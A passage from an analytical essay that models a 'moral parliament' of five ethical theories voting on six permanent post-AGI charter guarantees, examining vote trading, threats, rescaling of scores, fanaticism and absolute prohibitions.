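| Suffering-focused majority | 15 | 55 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Professional philosophers | 23 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 37 |

The scores stay the same, and delegates again vote sincerely and don't trade. Item 1 gets all 100 votes every time.

| Parliament | Votes for item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Adopted by majority | Adopted by expected choiceworthiness |
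|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Effective altruists | 83 | 90 | 67 | 23 | 17 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Rights-heavy | 90 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Suffering-focused majority | 45 | 95 | 70 | 25 | 55 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | All six |
| Professional philosophers | 92 | 63 | 31 | 32 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

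Only the torture ban and the material minimum pass by majority under all five sets of credences. Under expected choiceworthiness, the survival guarantee and protection for sentient AIs also pass every time. With effective altruists' credences, the human veto's result under this method is very close, with a credence-weighted score of −0.03. Moving one delegate from total utilitarianism to person-affecting ethics would make the score positive.

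### From survey answers to seats

The effective altruist parliament is based on the same 2019 survey as Rethink Priorities' version, which seems to be the latest survey with figures on moral theories. The quarter of utilitarians who leaned towards negative utilitarianism become 17 suffering-focused delegates, and the other utilitarians become 50 total utilitarians. Non-utilitarian consequentialists become person-affecting delegates, virtue ethicists become perfectionists, and deontologists become rights-based delegates. The 9.5% who answered "other" are shared among the last three groups.

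Each step is a judgment, since a non-utilitarian consequentialist might care about equality and have no person-affecting views at all. Even the count of 50 total utilitarians is doubtful. Rethink Priorities reports that only 58% of the utilitarians leaned towards the classical kind, which weighs pleasure and pain equally, and the remaining 17% had no opinion or gave another answer. If that 17% all belonged with the person-affecting delegates, protection for sentient AIs would lose about 11 votes and still pass with 56.

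The sample may also be unrepresentative. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, analysed 2,513 valid responses and warned that the survey mainly reached people who follow the movement's media. Nobody can correct for this, because the makeup of the whole movement is unknown. Men made up 71% of respondents and leaned more towards consequentialism than women did. Respondents also had to choose from four moral views that the survey didn't define. But item 4 would fail only if these problems had inflated the utilitarian share by at least 17 percentage points, which seems unlikely.

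The philosophers' parliament takes more guesswork. PhilPeople's figures for the three families happen to add up to 100, so they can serve directly as seats. Some respondents chose more than one family, while 21% chose only consequentialism, 20% only deontology and 25% only virtue ethics. Scaling these single-family shares up to 100 seats produces the same charter.

Total utilitarianism and suffering-focused ethics split the consequentialists' seats three to one. That ratio comes from effective altruists, and philosophers may divide quite differently. Person-affecting ethics gets no seats because the question didn't offer it as an answer, though some philosophers in each of the three groups may well hold such a view.

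Counting virtue ethicists as perfectionists affects the results most, because it gives 37 seats to delegates who oppose both AI items. The human veto would pass if 19 of those delegates supported it, and protection for sentient AIs would pass if 20 did. Virtue ethicists might also like the material minimum more than perfectionists do, since generosity and justice are traditional virtues. Under My Favourite Theory, perfectionism would determine every result in this parliament, and the material minimum would fail.

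The labels reveal little about how philosophers answer more specific questions in the same survey. Only 22% would push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley, fewer than the 31% who favour consequentialism. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. A philosopher can think that AIs will be conscious without wanting a permanent law to protect them, but these answers suggest more sympathy for item 4 than its 31 votes do. A survey on the six guarantees themselves would be more useful than any guess from labels.

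### Can survey shares stand in for credences?

Even with a perfect mapping, the share of people who favour a theory is not one person's credence in it. *Accounting for Context*, by Szabo and Modgil, uses shares as credences. If half a population prefers a deontological evaluation and half a consequentialist one, each theory gets a credence of 0.5. This is reasonable if the aim is to give each part of a population fair influence, but an individual who wants to know which theory is true needs a further reason to adopt the population's shares as their own credences.

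Allocating seats by membership rather than average credence can change the charter even when the parliament is meant to represent a group. Suppose 55% of a group identify with suffering-focused ethics, and the rest divide as in the suffering-focused parliament above. Each member has 60% credence in their own theory and 10% in each of the other four. If seats go by membership, suffering-focused ethics gets 55 seats. If they go by average credence, it gets 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 10 = 37.5. Although the members' beliefs are the same in both cases, the first parliament limits space settlement and rejects the survival guarantee, while the second accepts the guarantee and doesn't limit settlement.

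The same adjustment has less effect on the effective altruist parliament. Protection for sentient AIs still passes as long as respondents have, on average, at least 50% credence in their own theory and spread the rest evenly.

One can still argue that other people's views should affect one's credences. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports Bogosian's argument that when people disagree widely about ethics, a judgment based on a single theory is unlikely to be right.

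This is a good reason to spread one's credence, but it doesn't determine how. Philosophers read many of the same books and influence each other, so 1,741 answers are worth much less than 1,741 independent judgments. Selection is a bigger problem for the effective altruists. Many people presumably join the movement because they already find consequentialism convincing, so its popularity there is weak evidence that it is true. Dullaghan found that 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, compared with the 31% of philosophers who favour it. Someone who copies a survey has to choose which group to copy, and that choice alone can determine whether sentient AIs get permanent protection.

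Szabo and Modgil also argue that credences should change with the situation. In their main example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot calculates that the insulin will save more lives, but it has little time and computing power, and a better analysis would have shown that the shortage was about to end. They conclude that the duty to rescue the patient should take precedence even if most people prefer utilitarianism. They would also lower the credence in rule-based theories in situations that the rules weren't written for.

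Both adjustments seem to apply to a charter meant to last for millions of years. In the original parliament, halving the credences in total utilitarianism and suffering-focused ethics, then rescaling all credences to total 100%, gives the human veto 58% of the votes. With only the rights-based credence halved, protection for sentient AIs gets 51%. Halving all three leaves the veto with exactly half the votes, so neither AI item passes.

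I think these adjustments should be made to the scores rather than the credences. Someone who can't predict the consequences of a guarantee is unsure what utilitarianism recommends, but that doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. Adjusting the scores changes the result of a majority vote only if a score changes sign.

### When one theory has a majority

Once a single theory has more than 50 seats, the charter is that theory's favourite package. Newberry and Ord describe this as dictatorship by majority. The limit on space settlement fails with 50 suffering-focused delegates and becomes permanent with 51.

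This is hard to reconcile with the principle of Proportional Say, which Ecoffet and Lehman propose in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) and which holds that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and not depend on the details of its scores. The proportional split that Kaczmarek and colleagues favour for donations does not work here, because a limit on space settlement cannot be divided.

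In the suffering-focused parliament, the survival guarantee fails because 55 delegates score it at −3, while 45 score it between +2 and +10. The guarantee's credence-weighted score is +1.1, so it would pass under expected choiceworthiness. But that rule wouldn't protect the minority from the limit on space settlement, which would also pass, with a score of +2.9.

Newberry and Ord address the problem of majorities with proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The influence of suffering-focused ethics would then grow smoothly with its credence, with no jump at 50%. But if the original parliament actually held a separate draw for each item, it would have a 15% chance of adopting a limit on space settlement that 85 delegates oppose. All six draws would match the majority's decisions only about 20% of the time.

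Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates expect a lottery to decide the vote, but that the largest bloc actually wins. Under this rule, the 55 delegates in the suffering-focused parliament still have a reason to compromise. The table shows each theory's expected score from the lottery before and after two possible deals, assuming the delegates vote on whole packages and begin by voting for their favourites.

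| Theory | No deal | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 3.05 | 3.50 | 5.84 |
| Suffering-focused | 20.70 | 24.50 | 20.84 |
| Rights-based | 14.20 | 16.60 | 15.16 |
| Person-affecting | 14.90 | 17.30 | 14.93 |
| Perfectionist | −2.15 | −1.10 | −0.95 |

In deal 1, everyone except the total utilitarians votes for items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which win by 85 votes to 15. The charter regains the survival guarantee and keeps the limit on space settlement.

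In deal 2, the total utilitarians, the perfectionists, 14 rights-based delegates and 11 suffering-focused delegates vote for items 1 to 4. Another 44 suffering-focused delegates stay with their favourite package, and the remaining 11 delegates vote for items 1, 2, 3 and 5. Items 1 to 4 win by one vote, and the limit on space settlement fails even though a majority wanted it.

Every delegate prefers either deal to no deal. Suffering-focused delegates would hold out for the first, and total utilitarians for the second. Newberry and Ord's rules don't determine which deal the delegates would make, or therefore whether humanity could ever settle space.

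## Items that pass only through vote trading

In the original parliament, 90 of the 100 delegates, all but the perfectionists, would rather have both legal protection for sentient AIs (item 4) and the human veto (item 5) than neither, but a majority rejects each item when they are voted on separately. Delegates can pass both by trading votes. Total utilitarians gain 6 points from the protection and lose only 2 from the veto, while person-affecting delegates gain 8 from the veto and lose only 3 from the protection.

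If the 20 person-affecting delegates vote for the protection, it gets 65 votes instead of 45. If the 30 total utilitarians vote for the veto in return, it gets 75 instead of 45. Both items then pass, and the charter consists of items 1 to 5, the same package that expected choiceworthiness selects. Six delegates from each side would be enough, because each item starts six votes short of a majority.

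Suffering-focused and rights-based delegates could arrange the same result with a smaller loss. Each group would give up only 1 point by voting for the item it opposes, and the protection would pass with 70 votes and the veto with 60.

### The cost to outsiders

The perfectionists lose 5 of the 6 points they would get from items 1 to 3. Their ten votes were enough to defeat both AI items before the trade, but make no difference after it. The other delegates can't easily compensate them within the charter. Dropping the material minimum would return 1 point to the perfectionists but take 8 from the person-affecting delegates.

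*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that trades help the traders but can harm everyone else, and that everybody can end up worse off if everybody trades. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) goes through Riker and Brams's example, with three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six proposals pass. When each pair of voters makes one trade, each trade defeats two proposals.

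| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every trade, the two voters who make it gain 2 points each and the third voter loses 6. By the end, all six proposals have failed and everyone has lost 2 points. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that the same can happen when proposals need unanimous support.

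The charter trade is much better than this, because four of the five theories gain from it and the credence-weighted total rises from 13.4 to 16.5. But it may not be typical. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones 2024) models committees in which two members can swap votes on two issues without knowing each other's preferences. The swaps usually make the group worse off because they override majorities, which usually have more at stake in total since they have more members. The AI items are exceptions because their supporters care so much more than their opponents.

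### How the deal can fall apart

Suppose the parliament has already adopted items 1 to 3 and compares the possible additions two at a time.

| Preferred by the majority | Alternative | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both AI items | Neither | 90 to 10 |
| Neither | Protection alone | 55 to 45 |
| Neither | Veto alone | 55 to 45 |
| Protection alone | Both | 55 to 45 |
| Veto alone | Both | 55 to 45 |

These preferences form a cycle, like the one Newberry and Ord describe with three theories and three options. One majority prefers both items to neither, another prefers neither to the protection alone, and a third prefers the protection alone to both.

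If the items come up for separate votes, each side can do better by breaking its promise. Total utilitarians get 4 points if both sides keep the deal, but 6 if they vote against the veto after person-affecting delegates have voted for the protection. Person-affecting delegates get 5 points if both sides keep the deal and 8 if only they break it. A side that keeps its promise while the other breaks it ends up below zero. If each side expects the other to break its promise, neither item passes and both get zero.

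Legislators often face the same temptation, but they will need each other's votes again. Casella and Macé describe a model in which patient voters support each other's proposals because they fear losing support for their own later. A vote on permanent guarantees offers little opportunity to punish people by withdrawing support. Cooperation can be incomplete even in repeated votes. In the laboratory experiments they review, early proposals passed more often than later ones.

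The perfectionists could also try to break up the deal by offering to vote for the protection if its supporters drop the veto. Total utilitarians and suffering-focused delegates would each gain from accepting, and the perfectionists would lose 2 points instead of 5. In *Logrolling*, Miller (1999) considers such deals inherently unstable because the legislators left out can always propose removing one of the projects.

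### Vote trading and cycles

In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that vote trading would end cycles. The charter is a counterexample. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof of why this happens in general when a voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on the others, as in the charter's additive scores.

Separate majority votes on each item produce one package, and any other package settles at least one item against the wishes of the majority. A majority would prefer that other package with only that item reversed. The item-by-item result is therefore the only package that could survive every challenge. If a majority prefers some other package to it, then every package loses to another, and the majority preferences must form a cycle.

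In the charter vote, items 1 to 3 pass when each item is voted on separately. Of the 63 other possible packages, only the package of items 1 to 5 can beat that result, so items 4 and 5 can pass through vote trading.

Koehler claimed in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that vote trading and voting cycles require exactly the same preferences. Schwartz replied in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (1977) that trading can happen without a cycle and can lead the group away from an outcome that no majority wants to replace.

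Suppose that in the charter vote, total utilitarians scored the veto at −7 instead of −2, and person-affecting delegates scored the protection at −9 instead of −3. Each theory would then lose a point if both items passed, so 60 delegates would prefer neither. Suffering-focused and rights-based delegates would still gain from trading with each other, and their 40 votes, added to those of the other delegates who like each item, would pass both. The losers could retaliate by voting against the items they like, and each item would then fail with only 40 votes.

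Vote trading can end even when preferences form a cycle. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, treat votes as physical ballots that change hands, so nobody can go back on a trade. They prove that there is always a sequence of trades that leads to a stable result, in which no group can make all its members better off by trading again.

One trade is enough to reach a stable result in the charter vote. After the total utilitarians hand over their votes on the veto and the person-affecting delegates hand over theirs on the protection, the remaining opponents hold only 25 votes on the veto and 35 on the protection. The perfectionists can then no longer break up the deal by offering their ten votes to one side.

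### Making the deal binding

Delegates in an ordinary assembly can only promise their votes, so the order of voting matters. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) notes that under most consequentialist theories, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. He also suggests that a strict duty to keep promises could make deontologists more attractive trading partners. Total utilitarians should therefore vote for the veto first, and the rights-based delegates, who are most likely to keep their word, could then vote for the protection.

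A single binding vote on both items would be safer, and it would pass by 90 to 10. The motion would have to exclude amendments, because a majority would otherwise remove one of the items.

But a ban on amendments gives a lot of power to whoever writes the motion. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia in which each of three voters gains 3 points from one proposal and loses 2 from each of the other two. If all three proposals pass, everyone loses a point, so a motion containing all of them would fail. An agenda setter can still get them through by splitting each proposal in half and writing three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Each bill gives two of the three voters half a point, so all three pass and everyone ends up worse off.

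Casella and Macé are more optimistic about voting systems that let people shift their own votes between issues. Suppose each delegate has one ordinary vote on each AI item and one bonus vote to use on either. If every delegate uses the bonus where they have more at stake, the protection passes by 90 votes to 55 and the veto by 90 to 65, without anyone having to promise anything.

This works less well if delegates can predict each other's votes. Total utilitarians could use their bonus votes against the veto. It would then fail by 95 to 90, while the protection would still pass by 60 to 55. Such predictions would be easy in a moral parliament with published scores.

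### When there is something to trade

A vote is valuable in a trade only if it can change the result. Casella and Macé credit Riker and Brams with observing that when both traders gain, each must have given the other a deciding vote. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes that legislators have more reason to trade when votes are close.

With ten perfectionists, the trade on the AI items is useful only when total utilitarians and suffering-focused delegates together have 40 to 50 seats. Above 50, they can pass the protection by themselves and would only lose by adding the veto. Below 40, rights-based and person-affecting delegates have more than 50 seats and can pass the veto by themselves. The original parliament, with 45 seats on each side, is in the middle of that range.

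The width of this range always equals the number of perfectionists. If they had 20 seats, the range would run from 30 to 50, and if they had none, trading would be useful only in an exact tie. The other delegates need to trade only because the perfectionists oppose both items.

The effective altruist, rights-heavy and suffering-focused parliaments are outside the range. The philosophers' parliament is inside it because, with 37 perfectionists, it has only 31 votes for the protection and 32 for the veto. It has no person-affecting delegates, but its rights-based delegates could trade votes with its total utilitarians. The protection would then pass with 63 votes and the veto with 55, and perfectionism, the parliament's largest theory, would lose 5 points.

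### Why trading can't rescue the limit on space settlement

In the original parliament, suffering-focused delegates have 15 votes for a permanent limit on space settlement (item 6) and need 36 more. They could offer to support the human veto in return. Person-affecting delegates would accept, since they would gain 8 points from the veto and lose only 2 from the limit, but that brings the total to 35 votes. Rights-based delegates would refuse, because they would lose 4 points from the limit and gain only 3 from the veto.

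No other bargain would work either. The table compares items 1 to 3 with the best package that includes the limit, by the standards of each theory that would have to be won over.

| Theory | Seats | Items 1 to 3 | Best package with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Rights-based | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| Perfectionist | 10 | 6 | 1 |

These 65 delegates prefer items 1 to 3 over every package containing the limit. Any such package would also lose 85 to 15 against the same package without the limit.

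This protection disappears if delegates can't propose alternatives. Suppose an agenda setter offers a choice between no charter and a charter with items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Total utilitarians would still gain 2 points overall, and everyone except the perfectionists would vote for it. The limit would become permanent by 90 votes to 10, even though 85 delegates oppose it.

The result also depends on requiring a majority. Under Newberry and Ord's imagined lottery, suffering-focused and person-affecting delegates would both expect to gain by voting together for items 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their 35 votes would form the largest bloc and win if everyone else voted for their own favourite package. Total utilitarians and rights-based delegates could respond by combining their 55 votes behind items 1 to 5, which would also improve their expected scores.

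### Moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but cares a lot about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return he agrees to become a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

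People can also trade when they are on opposite sides of the same issue. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, their donations roughly cancel out. Both would prefer to send the money to a charity they both support, such as Oxfam.

The AI trade resembles Victoria and Paul's deal, except that either of them can end their deal at any time, which limits the damage from a bad deal and gives each a reason to behave well. If the AI items are permanent, a theory's delegates can't withdraw from the trade if they later regret it.

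Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that the gains from moral trade after AGI could be enormous. For example, people with common-sense values might want to turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, while total utilitarians would be happy with the other galaxies, so both could get nearly everything they want. Superintelligent AI could also make contracts that nobody can break.

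A permanent limit on space settlement could rule out this bargain. Total utilitarians' score of −10 for the limit understates this objection, because the limit would also rule out compromises that delegates for other theories might like. Suffering-focused delegates could reply that a bargain over galaxies would leave out the beings who might suffer in them.

Forethought is less hopeful about trade between views that all want as many resources as possible. Two religious groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Majority rule can also prevent trade, because a majority may ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority doesn't care much about it.

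Outsiders can lose from moral trade too, as the perfectionists do. Ord thinks such losses are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people with many different views take part, partly because trades also benefit outsiders. This is plausible for a large market with many trades, but less reassuring in a parliament with six items, where the perfectionists may never get a trade that more than makes up for their loss.

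### Bluffs

A trade is worthwhile only if the other side wouldn't have done its part anyway. Victoria has to trust that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian, and Paul has to trust that she wasn't about to give more to charity. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks it is especially hard to establish, because people don't always know what they themselves would have done. A contract can't solve the problem, since it governs only what people do after they sign it.

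Delegates could exploit this by pretending to oppose items they like. Total utilitarians score the material minimum at +1, but they could claim a score of −1 and demand something for their support. Jones points out that voters who have to state their preferences have a reason to lie about them to become more attractive trading partners. Ord mentions the related danger that people might start doing something objectionable in the hope of being paid to stop.

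Newberry and Ord suggest that a thought experiment can avoid dishonest voting by stipulating that delegates vote honestly. This is reasonable for a single person's moral parliament, because that person assigns all the scores, but it doesn't help when the seats represent real groups that report their own scores.

A single bloc would gain little by bluffing about items 1 to 3, because these items have more votes than they need. The table shows how many votes would remain if the most damaging bloc, or pair of blocs, switched sides.

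| Item | Votes in favour | After one bloc switches | After two blocs switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on torture | 100 | 70 | 45 |
| 2. No extermination or replacement | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| 3. Material minimum | 90 | 60 | 35 |

No single bloc can defeat any of the three items, but two blocs together can defeat each of them. In every row, the total utilitarians are the most damaging bloc, and they and the rights-based delegates are the most damaging pair.

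### Threats

The most worrying threat in the charter vote comes from a different pair, the total utilitarians and the suffering-focused delegates, who could threaten to vote against the material minimum unless the others accept legal protection for sentient AIs. If they carried out the threat, the material minimum would get only 45 votes and fail. Total utilitarians would then lose 1 point and suffering-focused delegates 2, but if the threat worked, they would gain 6 and 7 points respectively.

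The others would have good reason to give in. Rights-based delegates would lose 5 points if the material minimum failed but only 1 if they accepted the protection, and person-affecting delegates would lose 8 and 3 points respectively. If they did give in, the charter would contain items 1 to 4, and the protection's supporters would no longer have to accept a human veto in return.

The perfectionists could prevent this by promising to vote for the material minimum, which would bring it back to 55 votes. They dislike the minimum, but they prefer it alone to having both it and the protection. But to make the promise believable, they would have to resist letting the minimum fail, even though its failure would leave them a point better off.

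Rights-based and person-affecting delegates could similarly threaten to vote against the survival guarantee unless they get the veto. Without their support, the guarantee would get only 40 votes and fail. This threat is much less believable because they would lose 8 and 10 points respectively by carrying it out, more than either would gain from the veto.

Threats and trades can involve the same votes but have different effects. The rights-based and person-affecting delegates gain 2 and 5 points, respectively, when delegates trade the protection for the veto, but lose 1 and 3 when they give in to the threat. Forethought explains that victims of a threat may think the world would have been better if the person making it had never existed, even if they give in and the threat is never carried out.

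Even a small risk that someone carries out a threat could be very serious if bad outcomes matter more than good ones. Suppose one group doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless a group that does care hands over resources. The second group loses whether it complies or refuses. Suffering-focused ethics would be especially vulnerable to such threats, which gives its delegates another reason to want an enforceable ban on torture.

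Adopting items 1 to 3 before discussing AI would prevent delegates from blocking them to win concessions on AI. Under Nash bargaining, this order also keeps both AI items out of the charter. Under majority voting, the other delegates could still trade votes on the protection and the human veto and pass both in a single binding vote.

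## How the results change with the scores and the wording

A majority vote depends only on the signs of the scores, so one can test each of the 30 scores by reversing its sign alone. In the original parliament, only six reversals change the result, and all six concern AI. Legal protection for sentient AIs (item 4) passes if the rights-based, person-affecting or perfectionist delegates switch to supporting it. The human veto over AI (item 5) passes if the total utilitarian, suffering-focused or perfectionist delegates do. None of these six scores is lower than −3, so modest corrections to them could change which guarantees become permanent.

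### The rights-based score for AI protection

The rights-based score of −1 for item 4 is the easiest to dispute. In Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, the Kantian worldview counts only humans because it requires respect for the rights of rational creatures. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a Kantian who gives weight only to humans who already exist. It makes sense for a Kantian to leave out shrimp, but not an AI that can reason and act on principles, because Kant's ethics covers all rational beings, whatever they are made of.

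Suppose the rights-based delegates score item 4, AI protection, at +5. It then passes by 70 votes to 30 without any trading. In the original parliament, person-affecting delegates could vote for AI protection in return for total utilitarian votes for the human veto, but the total utilitarians no longer need their votes. The veto therefore stays at 45 votes and fails, so the charter after trading loses item 5 and keeps items 1 to 4.

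Rights-based delegates could still threaten to defeat the protection unless they got the veto. Total utilitarians would lose 6 points if the protection failed and only 2 if they gave in. But the threat isn't very believable, because the rights-based delegates would lose 5 points by carrying it out, more than the 3 they would gain from the veto.

Expected choiceworthiness is less sensitive to this correction. Item 4's weighted score rises from 1.8 to 3.3 and the veto's stays at 1.3, so both still pass.

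Changing one theory's score to zero could change the majority vote if its delegates then abstained and abstentions didn't count. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, distinguish what is permissible from what is morally best, and argue that people with some credence in non-consequentialist theories should compare sets of options instead of single ones. A rights-based theory might permit both adopting and rejecting item 4. If its delegates abstained, the item would pass by 45 votes to 30. If the suffering-focused delegates abstained on the human veto, which they score at −1, it would also pass, by 45 to 40. Both items would fail if passing required 51 of the 100 seats.

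### Raising the stakes of space settlement

Under expected choiceworthiness, a single extreme score can decide the result. Let s be the suffering-focused score for a permanent limit on space settlement (item 6). The item's credence-weighted score is

0.15s − 0.3 × 10 − 0.25 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.15s − 5

This is positive when s is above 33.3. The limit would then become permanent even though 85 delegates oppose it. At a score of 1,000, suffering-focused ethics would need less than 1% credence to decide the outcome, which is the problem of fanaticism.

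One remedy is to rescale the scores so that every theory's totals have the same variance across all 64 packages. Each item appears in half of the packages, so an item with score s adds s²/4 to the variance. A theory's standard deviation is therefore half the square root of the sum of its squared scores. For total utilitarianism, the squares sum to 9 + 4 + 1 + 36 + 4 + 100 = 154, so the standard deviation is about 6.2.

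| Theory | Credence | Standard deviation | Score for the limit | Rescaled score | Credence × rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 0.30 | 6.20 | −10 | −1.61 | −0.483 |
| Suffering-focused | 0.15 | 8.11 | +10 | +1.23 | +0.185 |
| Rights-based | 0.25 | 6.69 | −4 | −0.60 | −0.149 |
| Person-affecting | 0.20 | 8.02 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.050 |
| Perfectionist | 0.10 | 4.44 | −6 | −1.35 | −0.135 |
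| Total | 1.00 | | | | −0.63 |

If the suffering-focused score rises to 100, that theory's standard deviation rises to 50.4 and its rescaled score is 1.98. This adds 0.298 to the total instead of 0.185, but the total is still −0.52, so the limit fails. No suffering-focused score could make the limit pass, because the rescaled score can't exceed 2 and so adds at most 0.3, while the other four theories subtract 0.82. For the limit to pass, suffering-focused ethics would need a credence of at least 32%, however high its score.

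The extreme score also reduces the theory's influence on the torture ban. The theory's rescaled score for the ban falls from 1.23 to 0.20, because nearly all its influence now goes to the settlement limit.

The method of rescaling also affects the results. MacAskill and colleagues reject Lockhart's method, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad as that outcome. Sophie would have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%. Equalising the variance gives the ban less influence because most of the utilitarian scores lie close together.

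In the charter vote, the human veto passes if the theories' scores are rescaled to have equal variances, but fails if they are rescaled so that each theory's favourite package scores 100 points more than no charter. Both methods look fair, and the five moral theories give no reason to prefer either.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories with no common scale. Total utilitarianism and suffering-focused ethics may well have one, since both count suffering and disagree mainly about the value of happiness. If so, rescaling them to equal variance discards information about the two theories with the most at stake in item 6. A common scale would also make it odd to raise one score alone, since evidence that most space settlements would be miserable should raise both the total utilitarian and the suffering-focused scores for the limit. The limit could then pass without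 fanaticism, because several theories had come to favour it.

### Trimming the extremes

Other rules limit the influence of extreme scores without rescaling. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define fanaticism mathematically as a property of rules for combining scores. They propose two alternatives to expected choiceworthiness, based on a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values) and a median.

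If the parliament drops the 15 highest and 15 lowest of the delegates' 100 scores for each item, items 1 to 5 still pass. For the settlement limit, this removes all 15 suffering-focused scores, and the remaining scores average −5 however high the suffering-focused scores were. If the parliament drops only ten scores at each end, five suffering-focused scores remain, and the limit passes if they are above 80. Trimming therefore fully protects against a theory's extreme scores only if the theory's credence is no greater than the share of scores dropped at each end.

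Applied to one item at a time, the median gives the same result as a majority vote, because the median score is positive only when most scores are. Although the median is designed to resist fanaticism, applying it to whole packages selects all six items, including a limit on space settlement that 85 delegates oppose. The median score for that package is 19, compared with 16 for items 1 to 4 and 15 for items 1 to 5. The 40 total utilitarians and perfectionists score it at 0 and −5, but the median doesn't depend on how low the bottom 40 scores are.

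### Absolute prohibitions

Some rights-based theories forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and no ordinary score can express this. These prohibitions apply to the use of force, which a permanent guarantee often requires. Officials enforcing the torture ban might have to search every computer that could hold a suffering digital mind, including those of innocent people. A limit on space settlement might require stopping peaceful settlers from leaving.

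If rights-based delegates consider these acts absolutely wrong, a programmer could represent that as a very large penalty in their scores, a veto for those delegates, or a filter that removes forbidden items before the vote. The table shows the results of each method for the torture ban in the original parliament and for the settlement limit in the parliament with a suffering-focused majority.

| Encoding | Torture ban | Settlement limit |
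|---|---|---|
| Penalty, majority vote | Passes, 75 to 25 | Passes, 55 to 45 |
| Penalty, expected choiceworthiness | Fails if the rights-based score is below −13.6 | Fails if the rights-based score is below −23.3 |
| Veto | Fails unless the rights-based delegates waive it | Fails unless the rights-based delegates waive it |
| Filter | Never reaches a vote in this form | Never reaches a vote in this form |

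The penalty is the least satisfactory. In a majority vote, a penalty of a million has the same effect as one just large enough to make the score negative, so the majority can authorise something the theory forbids. Under expected choiceworthiness, the result depends on the size of the penalty, which the theory doesn't specify. Making the penalty infinite doesn't help. MacAskill and colleagues note that a person should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to act is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so its expected value is undefined. They reply that uncertainty about facts, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, raises the same problem. That is true, but it doesn't help the programmer choose the size of the penalty.

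A veto would enforce the prohibition but ignore credence, since one delegate could use it as effectively as 25. If every theory could veto each item it scored below zero, the original charter would contain only the torture ban. With the prohibition on searches, it would contain nothing. Delegates could also agree not to use a veto in return for votes on another item, which seems wrong for a prohibition meant to be absolute.

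Nobody can trade away a filter, and it lets the drafters rewrite an item before the vote. For example, they could keep the torture ban but allow searches only when there is evidence against the owner. Somebody still has to decide which theories' prohibitions belong in the filter and how much credence a theory needs for its prohibitions to count.

All three encodings struggle with risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether those reasons apply. Permanence makes excessive demands more likely. If enforcement had a 0.1% chance of seriously wronging an innocent person in each century, the chance that this would happen at least once in a million years would be over 99.99%. A filter with no tolerance for risk would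 therefore remove almost every guarantee that relies on force. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolutism by using expected utility theory to handle risk, so the objection may not be fatal, but a parliament would still need to decide how much risk to allow.

Many deontologists think it is sometimes permissible to harm an innocent person. For example, they accept that people may divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, because killing one is the lesser evil. Lazar and Graham argue in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that such acts are often permissible but not required. Someone who declines to divert the trolley does nothing wrong, even though diverting it would be better. Standard decision theory can't express this because it requires people to choose the best option.

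On Lazar and Graham's view, rights-based delegates might agree that officials may search innocent people's computers to stop extreme suffering, but deny that officials must do so. A guarantee that required enforcement would turn this permission into a permanent duty. The delegates might prefer a ban that allows officials to search without requiring them to, though this would protect victims less reliably.

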